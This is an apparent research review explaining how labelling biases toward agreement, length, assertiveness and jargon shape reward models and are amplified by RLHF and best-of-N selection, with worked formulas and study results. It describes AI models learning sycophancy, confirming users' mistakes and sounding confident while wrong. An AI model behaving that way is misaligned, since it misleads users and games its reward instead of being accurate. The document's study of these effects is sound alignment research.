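### The user's belief and the annotator's own

An annotator who thinks the user is wrong may still choose the answer that sides with the user, because it seems kinder or more supportive. Another may choose the same answer because it matches their own view and so seems correct, which Shapira and colleagues call self-agreement. The two cases produce the same label but require different remedies.

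Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is stronger when the person who writes the prompt also labels the answers, which they call author-coupled labelling. Someone who writes a prompt based on a misconception almost certainly believes it, so they will be biased towards an answer that confirms it over one that corrects it. Having someone else compare the answers should weaken this bias, because that person may not share the belief.

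Suppose, for illustration, that annotators who hold a misconception choose the answer that confirms it 80% of the time, and annotators who don't hold it choose that answer 30% of the time. With author-coupled labelling, the confirming answer wins 80% of comparisons. If independent annotators do the labelling and one in five of them holds the misconception, it wins $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.40$, or 40%, so the correction wins more often. But if 70% of them hold the misconception, the confirming answer still wins 65%. Independent annotators would therefore protect a dataset from rare misconceptions much better than from common ones.

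The benefit of changing who labels the answers depends on how much of the bias comes from annotators favouring answers that match their own views, which nobody has measured. If annotators favoured agreement purely out of kindness to the user, the change might make no difference. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture; their experiments scored answers with existing reward models and collected no new human labels.

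Sharma's results also can't settle whether annotators favour answers that match the user's beliefs or their own. The HH-RLHF annotators wrote their own prompts, so the user and the annotator were the same person. Shapira and colleagues cite the regression as consistent with annotators being supportive towards users whose beliefs they don't share, but it is equally consistent with annotators preferring answers they agree with. The misconception experiment used separate annotators, but there is no record of which misconceptions they believed. They chose the sycophantic answer more often for claims that Claude 2 rated as plausible, which could be because they believed those claims or because plausible claims are easier to defend.

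A proper test would have prompt writers and strangers state their beliefs about the topic, then label the same pairs of responses. If the conjecture holds, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena are more exposed to this bias than the InstructGPT data, where annotators mostly judged answers to other people's prompts. The prompt writer is usually the better judge on questions of taste or personal circumstances, however, so the argument for using strangers is strongest for factual questions.

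### Long answers with planted errors

Length is easier to study than agreement, because researchers can vary it while keeping track of which answers are accurate. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge. The answers were either correct or contained one minor factual error, about three minor factual errors, about three major ones, spelling mistakes or grammatical mistakes. GPT-4 wrote each of these six types at about 100 words and at about 50. The researchers read every answer and edited those that didn't match the intended type, so they knew which ones were accurate before anyone judged them.

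The major errors were obvious. One answer to a question about dealing with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 377 crowdworkers compared the answers in pairs, covering every combination in both orders (5,280 comparisons). They could declare a tie and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 pairs. "Expert" here means someone with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not a specialist in the topic.

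Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess that uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. Every kind of answer starts near 1000, and a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time.

| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers, 100 words | Crowdworkers, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
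| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

Crowdworkers rated every kind of long answer above every kind of short one. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while several major errors lowered it by only 66. By these ratings, a crowdworker would pick the long answer with major errors over the short correct one about 58% of the time.

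The experts also liked longer answers, but major errors lowered their rating of a long answer by 270 points, about twice as much as halving its length did. They would pick the short correct answer over the long one with major errors about 69% of the time. Wu and Aji conclude that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than short or ungrammatical ones. The ratings support this for crowdworkers, though only narrowly for grammar. Experts, however, rated answers with major factual errors lower than short or ungrammatical ones. The expert figures are rough, since some kinds of answer appeared in as few as 28 comparisons and a gap of 100 points could easily be chance.

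A follow-up experiment suggests that crowdworkers missed the errors rather than tolerated them. Wu and Aji asked them to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, short correct answers scored 963 points and short answers with major errors scored 955. Crowdworkers who had noticed the errors would surely have marked those answers down for accuracy.

Length also affected accuracy ratings. Neither the long nor the short correct answers contained errors, yet crowdworkers rated the long ones 93 points higher for accuracy, and experts rated them 140 points higher.

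### Length and confidence in an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied this effect of length on apparent accuracy more directly. They had a language model answer a question and then write explanations for its answer. Participants read the question and an explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most had no expertise in the topics and had to rely largely on the text.

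In one experiment, the researchers gave 179 people nine types of explanation, which combined three lengths with three levels of expressed certainty. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers checked them against the answer keys of two standard question sets, and the models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions used.

Longer explanations made participants more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not come with better accuracy. In another experiment, people who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the models were right. Their estimates improved when the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, so people can make good use of a cue that, unlike length, is informative.

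These experiments isolate the effect that Wu and Aji's accuracy ratings suggest, although they don't measure preference, because participants didn't choose between answers. Like assertiveness, length can therefore win votes indirectly, by making an answer seem more accurate.

### Programmers who could run the code

Crowdworkers with no time or expertise might be unusually easy to impress. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) worked with people who were better able to check answers. The researchers collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and compared them with the answers the askers had accepted.

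The researchers again assessed accuracy separately from the participants' preferences. They spent about 216 hours labelling the answers sentence by sentence, consulting official documentation and other sources. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and unnecessary material in 77%. They tested the free version of ChatGPT from 2023, so these rates don't describe current models.

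Twelve programmers, most of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones for up to eight of the questions. They had 20 minutes and completed about five questions each. They could search the web and run the code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

According to the version published in 2024, participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They failed to identify incorrect answers 39.34% of the time.

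That last figure, 77%, is weak evidence that errors attracted people. Kabir and colleagues had chosen eight questions, five of which ChatGPT had answered incorrectly, so participants who ignored correctness would have been choosing a wrong answer about 62% of the time when they preferred ChatGPT. They judged only 56 pairs and preferred ChatGPT in about 20 of them. In a sample that small, the difference between 62% and 77% is about three answers, which chance can easily explain.

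In interviews afterwards, seven of the twelve participants said that ChatGPT's thorough, logical and readable explanations had led them to believe a wrong answer, and six blamed their own lack of expertise for missing errors. Four liked ChatGPT's polite and well-structured language, while two preferred the casual style of the human answers. Participants correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so their opinions of ChatGPT may have affected some choices.

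Longer answers had no obvious advantage in this experiment. ChatGPT's answers were longer on average across the full set of questions, but participants rated the human answers as more concise and more useful, and the two as about equally complete. People who have a practical problem to solve and some time to check the answers may be much less impressed by extra words than crowdworkers are.

### When the preference is legitimate

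A preference for longer answers can be legitimate, because people often want more detail. Wu and Aji also make this point. Longer answers tend to contain more information, and level of detail was one of the criteria for their judges. An answer of 100 words can suggest more ways to deal with stress than one of 50, so a preference for the longer of two correct answers is not a fault in the labels. The same is true of a preference for numbered steps in a recipe, or for a table when the user wants to compare several products.

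A preference for length or formatting is a bias only when the feature adds nothing or hides an error. By that standard, crowdworkers who chose long answers with major errors over short correct ones showed a bias. So did the people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment who became more confident because an explanation was longer, since the extra text contained no information about whether the answer was right. Enjoying a longer explanation or learning from it is a legitimate reason to prefer it, but not to think it more likely to be true.

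The same standard works for agreement. Shapira and colleagues count agreement as sycophancy only when the user's belief is false, and a label that favours agreeing with a user who is right needs no correction.

Whether extra material in an answer is useful can depend on the reader. Among the ChatGPT answers with unnecessary material, Kabir and colleagues found repetition in 46%, unneeded background in 33%, and irrelevant content in 22%. Repetition and irrelevant content help almost nobody, but a beginner may need a definition that an experienced programmer doesn't. Without knowing who asked the question, a researcher can't always tell whether an annotator rewarded padding or a helpful explanation.

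There is less evidence on formatting alone. Kabir and colleagues gave both answers in a pair the same fonts and code formatting so that participants couldn't easily tell them apart by appearance. Their results therefore provide little evidence about visual layout. In Sharma's regression, a "structured" answer meant one with a clear and logical organisation, which doesn't require headings or bullet points. A better test would present the same sentences with and without such formatting. Public votes offer a different kind of evidence, and Chatbot Arena's leaderboard has a statistical adjustment for length and formatting called style control.

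It can also be reasonable for annotators to use length as a shortcut. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of the pairs in a dataset. An annotator who always picks the longer one is right 60% of the time without reading anything, and someone in a hurry may do better this way than by judging the content carelessly. But the resulting labels also favour the longer answer in the other 40% of pairs, and a language model can add words much more easily than substance. Once it does (and RLHF has often made answers longer), the longer answer may stop being better in most pairs, but training on the old labels would still reward length.

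## How a labelling bias becomes a reward

Preference labels rarely come with reasons, so nothing in a reward model's training data marks accuracy as the intended reason for a choice and confident wording as an unintended influence. Any feature that helps predict the choices can therefore affect the score, whether or not the people who collected the labels wanted it to.

### A score with two features

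Take an invented case in which annotators respond to only two things. Being true adds 0.4 to an answer's score, and sounding assertive adds 0.8:

$$r = 0.4\,T + 0.8\,A$$

Here $T$ is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, and $A$ is 1 for an assertive answer and 0 for a hedged one. An assertive false answer scores 0.8 and a hedged true one scores 0.4. By the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators choose the assertive false answer over the hedged true one with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or about 60% of the time.

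| One answer | The other answer | Score gap | How often the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False, same tone | 0.4 | 60% |
| Assertive | Hedged, equally accurate | 0.8 | 69% |
| Assertive and true | Hedged and false | 1.2 | 77% |
| Assertive and false | Hedged and true | 0.4 | 60% |

These annotators usually choose the true answer when the tone is the same, but they give truth half as much weight as tone.

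Now suppose that developers train a reward model on these choices, with a weight for each feature that starts at zero. After each pair, training changes the weight of feature $j$ in proportion to

$$(1-p)\,\big(f_j^{\,w} - f_j^{\,l}\big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the annotator's actual choice, and the second bracket is the amount of the feature in the chosen answer minus the amount in the rejected one. If both answers are equally assertive, that bracket is zero and the pair leaves the weight for assertiveness alone. If only the chosen answer is assertive, the weight goes up, and it goes up more if the model had given that choice a low probability.

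In 100 pairs that differ only in tone, annotators choose the assertive answer 69 times. At the start $p$ is 0.5 for every pair, so 69 pairs push the weight up and 31 push it down, each with a force of 0.5. The pushes cancel when the weight reaches 0.8. The model then gives the assertive answer a 69% chance, and 69 pushes of 0.31 balance 31 pushes of 0.69. Training has succeeded, because the reward model now predicts the annotators' choices as well as possible. Better training would not remove the preference for assertiveness, because that preference is part of what the model is trained to predict.

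The result can be worse if the reward model has trouble detecting truth. It can't look up a date, for example, and may not have learned the right one. Suppose it can't tell true answers from false ones, and that among pairs that differ in tone, the assertive answer is the only true one in 40%, the only false one in 10%, and as accurate as the other in the rest. Annotators will then choose the assertive answer about 71% of the time, and the weight on assertiveness will settle at 0.91 instead of 0.8. The weight is higher because it includes some of the effect of truth, which annotators noticed but the reward model couldn't detect.

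*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that, unlike an ordinary one, is given a list of features and scores an answer by their weighted sum. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that redescribes a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The reward model learns a weight for each feature from preference pairs. One feature with a positive weight was active in text about calculations and programming. The weight is the same whether an answer full of calculations deserves its higher score because it solves the problem or only looks technical.

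There is also some evidence that simple features help predict human labels. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, had ten language models predict the choices in HH-RLHF. Given only the text, all ten scored below 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers added the answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal, the best model reached 0.84. Each feature alone had only a weak effect. Part of the gain is legitimate, since the collectors of HH-RLHF wanted harmless answers as well as helpful ones, and refusing a dangerous request is often right.

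### Which comparisons create the bias

Shapira and colleagues worked out what annotators' choices must look like for the reward to favour agreement with the user. When the user states a false belief in a prompt, the possible answers fall into two groups, those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can raise one group's rewards above the other's.

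For each mixed pair, let $P$ be the probability that annotators choose the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues take the average log-odds over the mixed pairs that the starting model would produce:

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

The log-odds are 0 when annotators are evenly split, 0.41 when they prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time, and 2.2 when they prefer it 90% of the time.

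If annotators' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula, $B$ is exactly the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. The proof is short. Training does best when the reward model's probabilities equal the annotators' real ones, and with unlimited data and a flexible enough model it can reach that point. Turning the formula around then gives, for every mixed pair,

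$$r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}} = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

and averaging both sides gives the result. If $B$ is positive, agreement gets the higher average reward.

Agreement can win most mixed pairs and still get a lower average reward than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, but its average log-odds are $0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60)$, or about −0.09, so its average reward is slightly lower. The absurd answers pull the average down sharply because a 1% chance of winning corresponds to a very large score gap in the formula. Shapira and colleagues prove that such cases exist however close the overall win rate is to 100%.

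Researchers therefore can't predict the average reward just by counting how often annotators side with the user. They also need to know how lopsided each comparison is. A single label per pair isn't enough for this, so they would need repeated labels or a fitted model to estimate $P$. The negative average in the example also doesn't show that the bias is harmless, because the plausible agreeing answers still score higher than the corrections.

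Real preferences may not fit the formula at all. It requires log-odds to add up, so that the gap between answers A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and people's choices don't have to obey this. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.32 but agreement gets the lower average reward. They also show how large $B$ must be to rule this out. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error in predicting mixed pairs, and suppose that all the probabilities involved lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

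$$\text{average reward gap} \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the average error is 2 percentage points and the probabilities are between 10% and 90%, agreement is certain to get the higher average reward once $B$ exceeds 0.22, the log-odds of a win rate of roughly 56%.

The theory also explains why a politically balanced dataset can still teach sycophancy. $B$ measures a preference for whatever the user in a particular prompt believes, so it can be positive for two users with opposite views on the same topic. A reward model trained on labels for both users' prompts can learn to reward agreement without learning to favour either side.

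### Rewards for agreeing with a mistake

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from existing tests and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged an answer that the model had already given. The researchers had a language model write 128 answers to each prompt, 64 with a hidden instruction to support the user and 64 with a hidden instruction to put accuracy first.

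Three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters scored all the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers got the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

These reward models favoured the correction on most prompts. If they had ignored both accuracy and agreement, we might expect them to favour it on about half. But training on these scores would still reward a model for confirming the user's mistake on about one prompt in three, which is a lot for questions with known answers.

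The hidden instructions may have changed more than whether the answers agreed with the user. The researchers point out that the supportive answers may have sounded more encouraging or more assertive, and they did not control for length or sentiment. In their example prompt, a user suggests that muscle turns into fat without exercise. The agreeing answer begins "Yes, you're basically right", while the correction begins by saying no. A reward model that gives higher scores to friendly openings would favour the first answer even if agreement itself added nothing to the score.

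The experiment also didn't measure $P$, so we can't trace the rewards back to the annotators. Shapira and colleagues chose reward models trained on human comparisons, which makes annotators a plausible source. Another is gaps in what the reward models learned. A small reward model that hasn't learned whether muscle turns into fat may not score the correction higher, even if every annotator who labelled its training data knew the answer.

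### Confident wording in reward models

The open reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested scored hedged openings such as "I think it's" much lower than plain ones. The more recent *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such preferences without starting from a fixed list of features.

He et al. trained a language model to explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. To check an explanation, a second language model edits both answers, adding the supposedly rewarded behaviour to the lower-scoring one and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. They then paired explanations that passed with ones that failed, and used these preference pairs to improve the explainer.

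For one of the three reward models studied, the best explainer passed this test 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without special training. More than half of the best explainer's suggestions failed in at least one direction, so a single explanation needs further testing before it can be treated as a finding.

The researchers used 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an open reward model, and filtered and grouped the explanations into six suspected biases. Four were padding, polished language, repeating the user's context and adding material beyond the question. The fifth was "assertive decisiveness", which they illustrated by changing "You can expect around 70% accuracy" to "You should expect around 70% accuracy". The sixth, adding a precise statement of uncertainty such as "roughly 80–90% confidence", seems to be a bias in the opposite direction.

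The last two could both make an answer sound more expert. If so, a reward model might penalise a vague personal hedge and reward a numerical one, even if the number is made up. He and colleagues did not test that comparison directly, and they give no separate effect size for any of the six. Their explainer was trained on examples built around known biases, so it is less surprising that it found padding and flattering attention to the user's context.

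The researchers then trained the reward models on answers rewritten to show these behaviours without being any better. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a test of resistance to superficial tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from extra training rather than from targeting the six behaviours. Targeting them helped more on a broader test of judging biases, where the score was 74.5% with the targeted data and 70.1% with the ordinary data. This is evidence that the six behaviours affect scores, but it doesn't show whether annotators were the first to reward them.

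### People's choices and reward models' scores

If reward models only copied annotators, they should respond to a feature in about the same way as people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* on length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature they used 100 questions and counterfactual pairs, in which a language model had rewritten an answer to contain more of that feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four open reward models, built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, scored the same pairs.

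People mildly disliked the five features, while the reward models gave them higher scores. Averaged over the features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. The reward models ranked 39.4% of pairs differently from the human majority.

The averages hide large differences between features. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. For sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. The clearest conflicts were over jargon and vagueness, where the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half of the time. (Three commercial language models acting as judges were worse on flattery. They chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about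 half of the time.)

This kind of comparison has some exaggeration built in, because a reward model gives each answer a fixed score. Even a tiny bonus for jargon decides every pair that is otherwise equal. If people choose the jargon version 54% of the time, a reward model that has learned this preference perfectly will score that version higher in 100% of such pairs. A majority of three people would choose it only about 56% of the time. Fixed scores can turn a weak preference into a strong one, but they can't turn a dislike into a preference, so they don't explain the results for jargon and vagueness.

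To find the cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, which had been used to train all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. By the reasoning in the two-feature example, a reward model that had no other information about the answers would learn to add 0.64 for structure and 0.18 for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe these as human choices and suggest that training turned slight human leanings into strong model preferences.

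### Who labelled the Skywork data

Most of the choices in this collection were not human. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the sources of its 81,973 pairs.

| Source | Pairs | What decided which answer was better |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four sets) | 59,539 (73%) | ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 (10%) | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 (9%) | People's helpfulness ratings |
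| WildGuardMix | 6,709 (8%) | A rule about refusals, applied to existing labels |

Liu and colleagues mark only HelpSteer2 and WildGuardMix as human, which together make up 17% of the pairs. That figure overstates the share based on human preference, because no annotator had to compare the two answers in a WildGuardMix pair. Liu and colleagues instead used labels showing whether a prompt was harmful and whether an answer refused, and counted the refusal as better for a harmful prompt and the compliant answer as better for a harmless one. Only the 9% of pairs from HelpSteer2 rest on people's opinions of how helpful an answer was.

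Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version of the collection, with about 77,000 pairs. If that version was made only by removing pairs from the earlier one, at most about 18% of its pairs can be marked as human-labelled. A random sample of 2,500 pairs would then contain at least 2,000 labelled by ArmoRM or GPT-4.

In the Magpie sets, a language model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers ArmoRM scored highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected ones. The 65.5% preference for structured answers therefore probably comes largely from ArmoRM. Liu and colleagues suspected that its ratings were biased, because it often scored answers from a model with 8 billion parameters higher than answers from models with 70 billion. They subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores, but this only affected which pairs they kept, not which answer in each pair was chosen.

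*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* shows that some widely used reward models favour jargon and vague claims that people dislike. Some of these preferences may still have come from people originally, if ArmoRM learned them from human labels. But the paper's comparison can't show that reward models exaggerate their annotators' biases, because those annotators were mostly other models. To measure exaggeration, researchers would have to train a reward model on one group's labels and then have the same group judge the controlled pairs.

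Skywork isn't unusual in this respect. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier public collection of about 700,000 pairs in which more than half of the labels came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Preferences from before the labels

A reward model can also have preferences that come from neither people nor AI judges. Developers usually start from a language model that has already learned from huge amounts of text (its pretraining) and adapt it to produce a score. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the choice of starting model affects the scores.

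Christian and colleagues gave ten leading open reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as the answer. Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. On average, five of the ten top-scoring answers for Gemma-based models were about relationships and none were about achievement. For Llama-based models, an average of 3.67 were about relationships and 2.33 about achievement. In an earlier study that Christian and colleagues cite, two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their highest scores to versions of "Love" and "Freedom".

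The researchers found the same split in the probabilities that the underlying Llama and Gemma language models assigned to the words before any reward training. They then trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 Skywork preference pairs, the gap narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training.

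More data reduced the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. With a different collection, the difference largely faded at around 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team had used a training method designed to preserve abilities of the original language model, which may have preserved its values too.

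The update rule in the two-feature example suggests why such preferences can survive. A pair changes the weight of a feature only if its two answers differ in that feature. Few preference pairs contrast love with freedom, so training has little opportunity to change a preference between them inherited from the starting model. Length and tone differ in almost every pair, so we expect labels to influence them much more. But Christian and colleagues studied values expressed in single words and did not measure length, tone or agreement. A developer who finds that a reward model favours confident wording could test whether the preference is inherited by training a second reward model on the same labels from a different starting model.

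## How optimisation against the reward changes the model

A reward model scores answers, and its scores affect users once developers optimise a language model against them. This optimisation can turn a slight preference in the reward model into something the language model does almost every time.

### Why a small gap can have a large effect

The invented annotators from earlier give an answer 0.4 points for being true and 0.8 for sounding assertive. Suppose a model is unsure about a question and writes a hedged, true answer half the time and an assertive, false answer the other half. The true answer scores 0.4 and the false one scores 0.8. Given that gap of 0.4, the annotators would choose the false answer about 60% of the time.

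RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first part is the average score of the model's answers to prompt $x$. The second is the penalty for departing from the base model, which here means the model as it was just before RLHF. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old ones. The number $k$ is the optimisation strength, and a higher $k$ makes departures cheaper. (It is 1 divided by the penalty strength $\beta$ in the derivation of direct preference optimisation.)

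The best solution is the one in that derivation, which multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a weight that grows with the answer's score:

$$\pi_k(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z_k(x)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)}$$

$Z_k(x)$ again cancels when we compare two answers:

$$\frac{\pi_k(A|x)}{\pi_k(B|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(B|x)}\; e^{k(r_A-r_B)}$$

If the gap stays at 0.4, the odds of an assertive answer grow by a factor of $e^{0.4k}$. The table shows the resulting share of assertive answers for three starting points.

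| Optimisation strength $k$ | Growth in the odds | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7.4 times | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 10 | 55 times | 98% | 86% | 36% |

At optimisation strength 1, a model that started out writing the false answer 50% of the time writes it 60% of the time, exactly as often as annotators would choose it. At strength 10, it writes the false answer 98% of the time. The reward model has copied the annotators' preference without error, so the exaggeration comes entirely from optimisation.

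The same arithmetic can also make a model more accurate. Suppose that on an easier question the base model writes all four combinations of true or false and assertive or hedged equally often. Optimisation at strength 5 then raises the share of true answers from 50% to 88% and the share of assertive answers from 50% to 98%. Nearly all of the remaining false answers sound sure. The two rewards conflict only on questions where the model has no answer that is both assertive and true.

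### Which behaviours grow

Real answers don't come in two kinds with fixed scores. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result that covers any reward and any behaviour. Let $g(x,y)$ measure the behaviour in an answer, for example 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z_k(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{k r}\big)$$

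The left side is how much the behaviour increases. The covariance on the right is positive if the base model's answers that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights than those that don't. So RLHF increases a behaviour exactly when the base model's high-scoring answers show it more than its low-scoring ones do.

The proof starts from the new average of $g$, which is the base model's average of $g\,e^{kr}$ divided by $Z_k$, where $Z_k$ is the base model's average of $e^{kr}$. Subtracting the old average of $g$ leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{kr}$ under the base model, divided by $Z_k$. We can check this on the example at strength 5. If a hedged answer has weight 1, an assertive one has weight 7.39, so $Z_k$ is 4.19 and the covariance is 1.60. Dividing the covariance by $Z_k$ gives 0.38, which raises the original 50% to 88%, as in the table.

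When optimisation is weak, the weights are nearly proportional to the scores themselves. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, with base share $p$, the increase is then roughly

$$k\;p(1-p)\;\big(\text{average score with the behaviour} - \text{average score without it}\big)$$

The bracket is the average reward gap that the annotators' choices produce, as the previous section explained. The formula depends only on the base model and the reward, so researchers can in principle work out before any training whether a behaviour will grow.

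### When the behaviour doesn't grow

If accurate answers score higher than mistaken ones, the bracket is negative and optimisation removes the mistake instead of amplifying it. Developers hope RLHF will work this way.

It also fails if the base model hardly varies on the feature, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. Shapira and colleagues give the case of a model so confident in what it knows that it almost never endorses the user's mistake, and they write that this "effectively eliminates" the effect. That is true of weak optimisation, but strong optimisation can still make a rare behaviour much more common. In the table's last column, at strength 10, a behaviour in 1% of answers grows to 36%, and a behaviour in one of every 10,000 answers grows to about half a per cent. In practice, though, training can't reinforce an answer that the model never happens to write.

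Strong optimisation can even reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% are superb and score 3, so that agreement scores much higher on average. If the base model agrees half of the time, it agrees 70% of the time at strength 1, but 60% at strength 2 and only 20% at strength 3, because the weight of the few superb corrections grows fastest. (These numbers are an instance of a general case given by Shapira and colleagues.) Equally, a few brilliantly flattering answers could come to dominate even though flattery scores badly on average. Comparing average scores therefore predicts the effect of weak optimisation much better than that of strong optimisation.

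All of this describes an ideal optimum. Real training stops before reaching it, and a language model can't adjust its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to others.

### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can also apply optimisation pressure without training. In best-of-N, the model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a gap in score of 0.0004 has the same effect as a gap of 0.4. If half of the base model's answers are assertive and every assertive answer outscores every hedged one, best-of-4 returns a hedged answer only when all four are hedged. The probability of that is $(1/2)^4$, or about 6%, so the chosen answer is assertive about 94% of the time.

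The scores of assertive and unassertive answers usually overlap, because answers also differ in other qualities. Suppose those qualities spread the scores in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and assertiveness adds 0.4. Best-of-4 then picks an assertive answer about 60% of the time, and best-of-64 about 72%. The effect of a small gap depends on how much the other qualities affect the scores.

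Shapira and colleagues have an exact formula here too. Write $U(y)$ for the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than $y$. The behaviour then changes by

$$N\;\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\big(g,\; U^{\,N-1}\big)$$

As $N$ grows, $U^{N-1}$ shrinks towards zero for every answer except those near the top, so the result depends increasingly on what the highest-scoring answers have in common.

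They tested the prediction on real models. They took prompts containing a user's mistake and grouped them by whether answers that agreed with the user had earned a higher average reward in their earlier measurements. For each prompt, they generated $N$ answers with a version of Llama 3 that had not yet gone through RLHF, then selected the one the reward model scored highest. As $N$ grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had earned the higher reward, and less often on the rest.

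The same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, so the setup nearly guarantees some of this success. The result is still informative, because the researchers had measured the gap on answers that other models wrote under hidden instructions. If the gap had come only from the tone of those answers, it might not have predicted anything about answers written without such instructions.

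A public Llama 3 checkpoint with the same starting point and full RLHF training was also more sycophantic than the version without RLHF. This is weaker support for the theory because there is no known connection between that checkpoint's training and the reward model in the test. The result is consistent with what Yao and colleagues found in open models before and after later training.

### How much of the reward came from length

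Length is the best-measured example of a small preference that became a large change in the model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual RLHF algorithm at the time, to train Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three preference datasets. Only one dataset, WebGPT, had labels from annotators. In the second, upvotes on the Stack Exchange websites decided which answer was better. In the third, RLCD, a language model wrote the preferred answers when instructed to be helpful and the rejected ones when instructed to be unhelpful.

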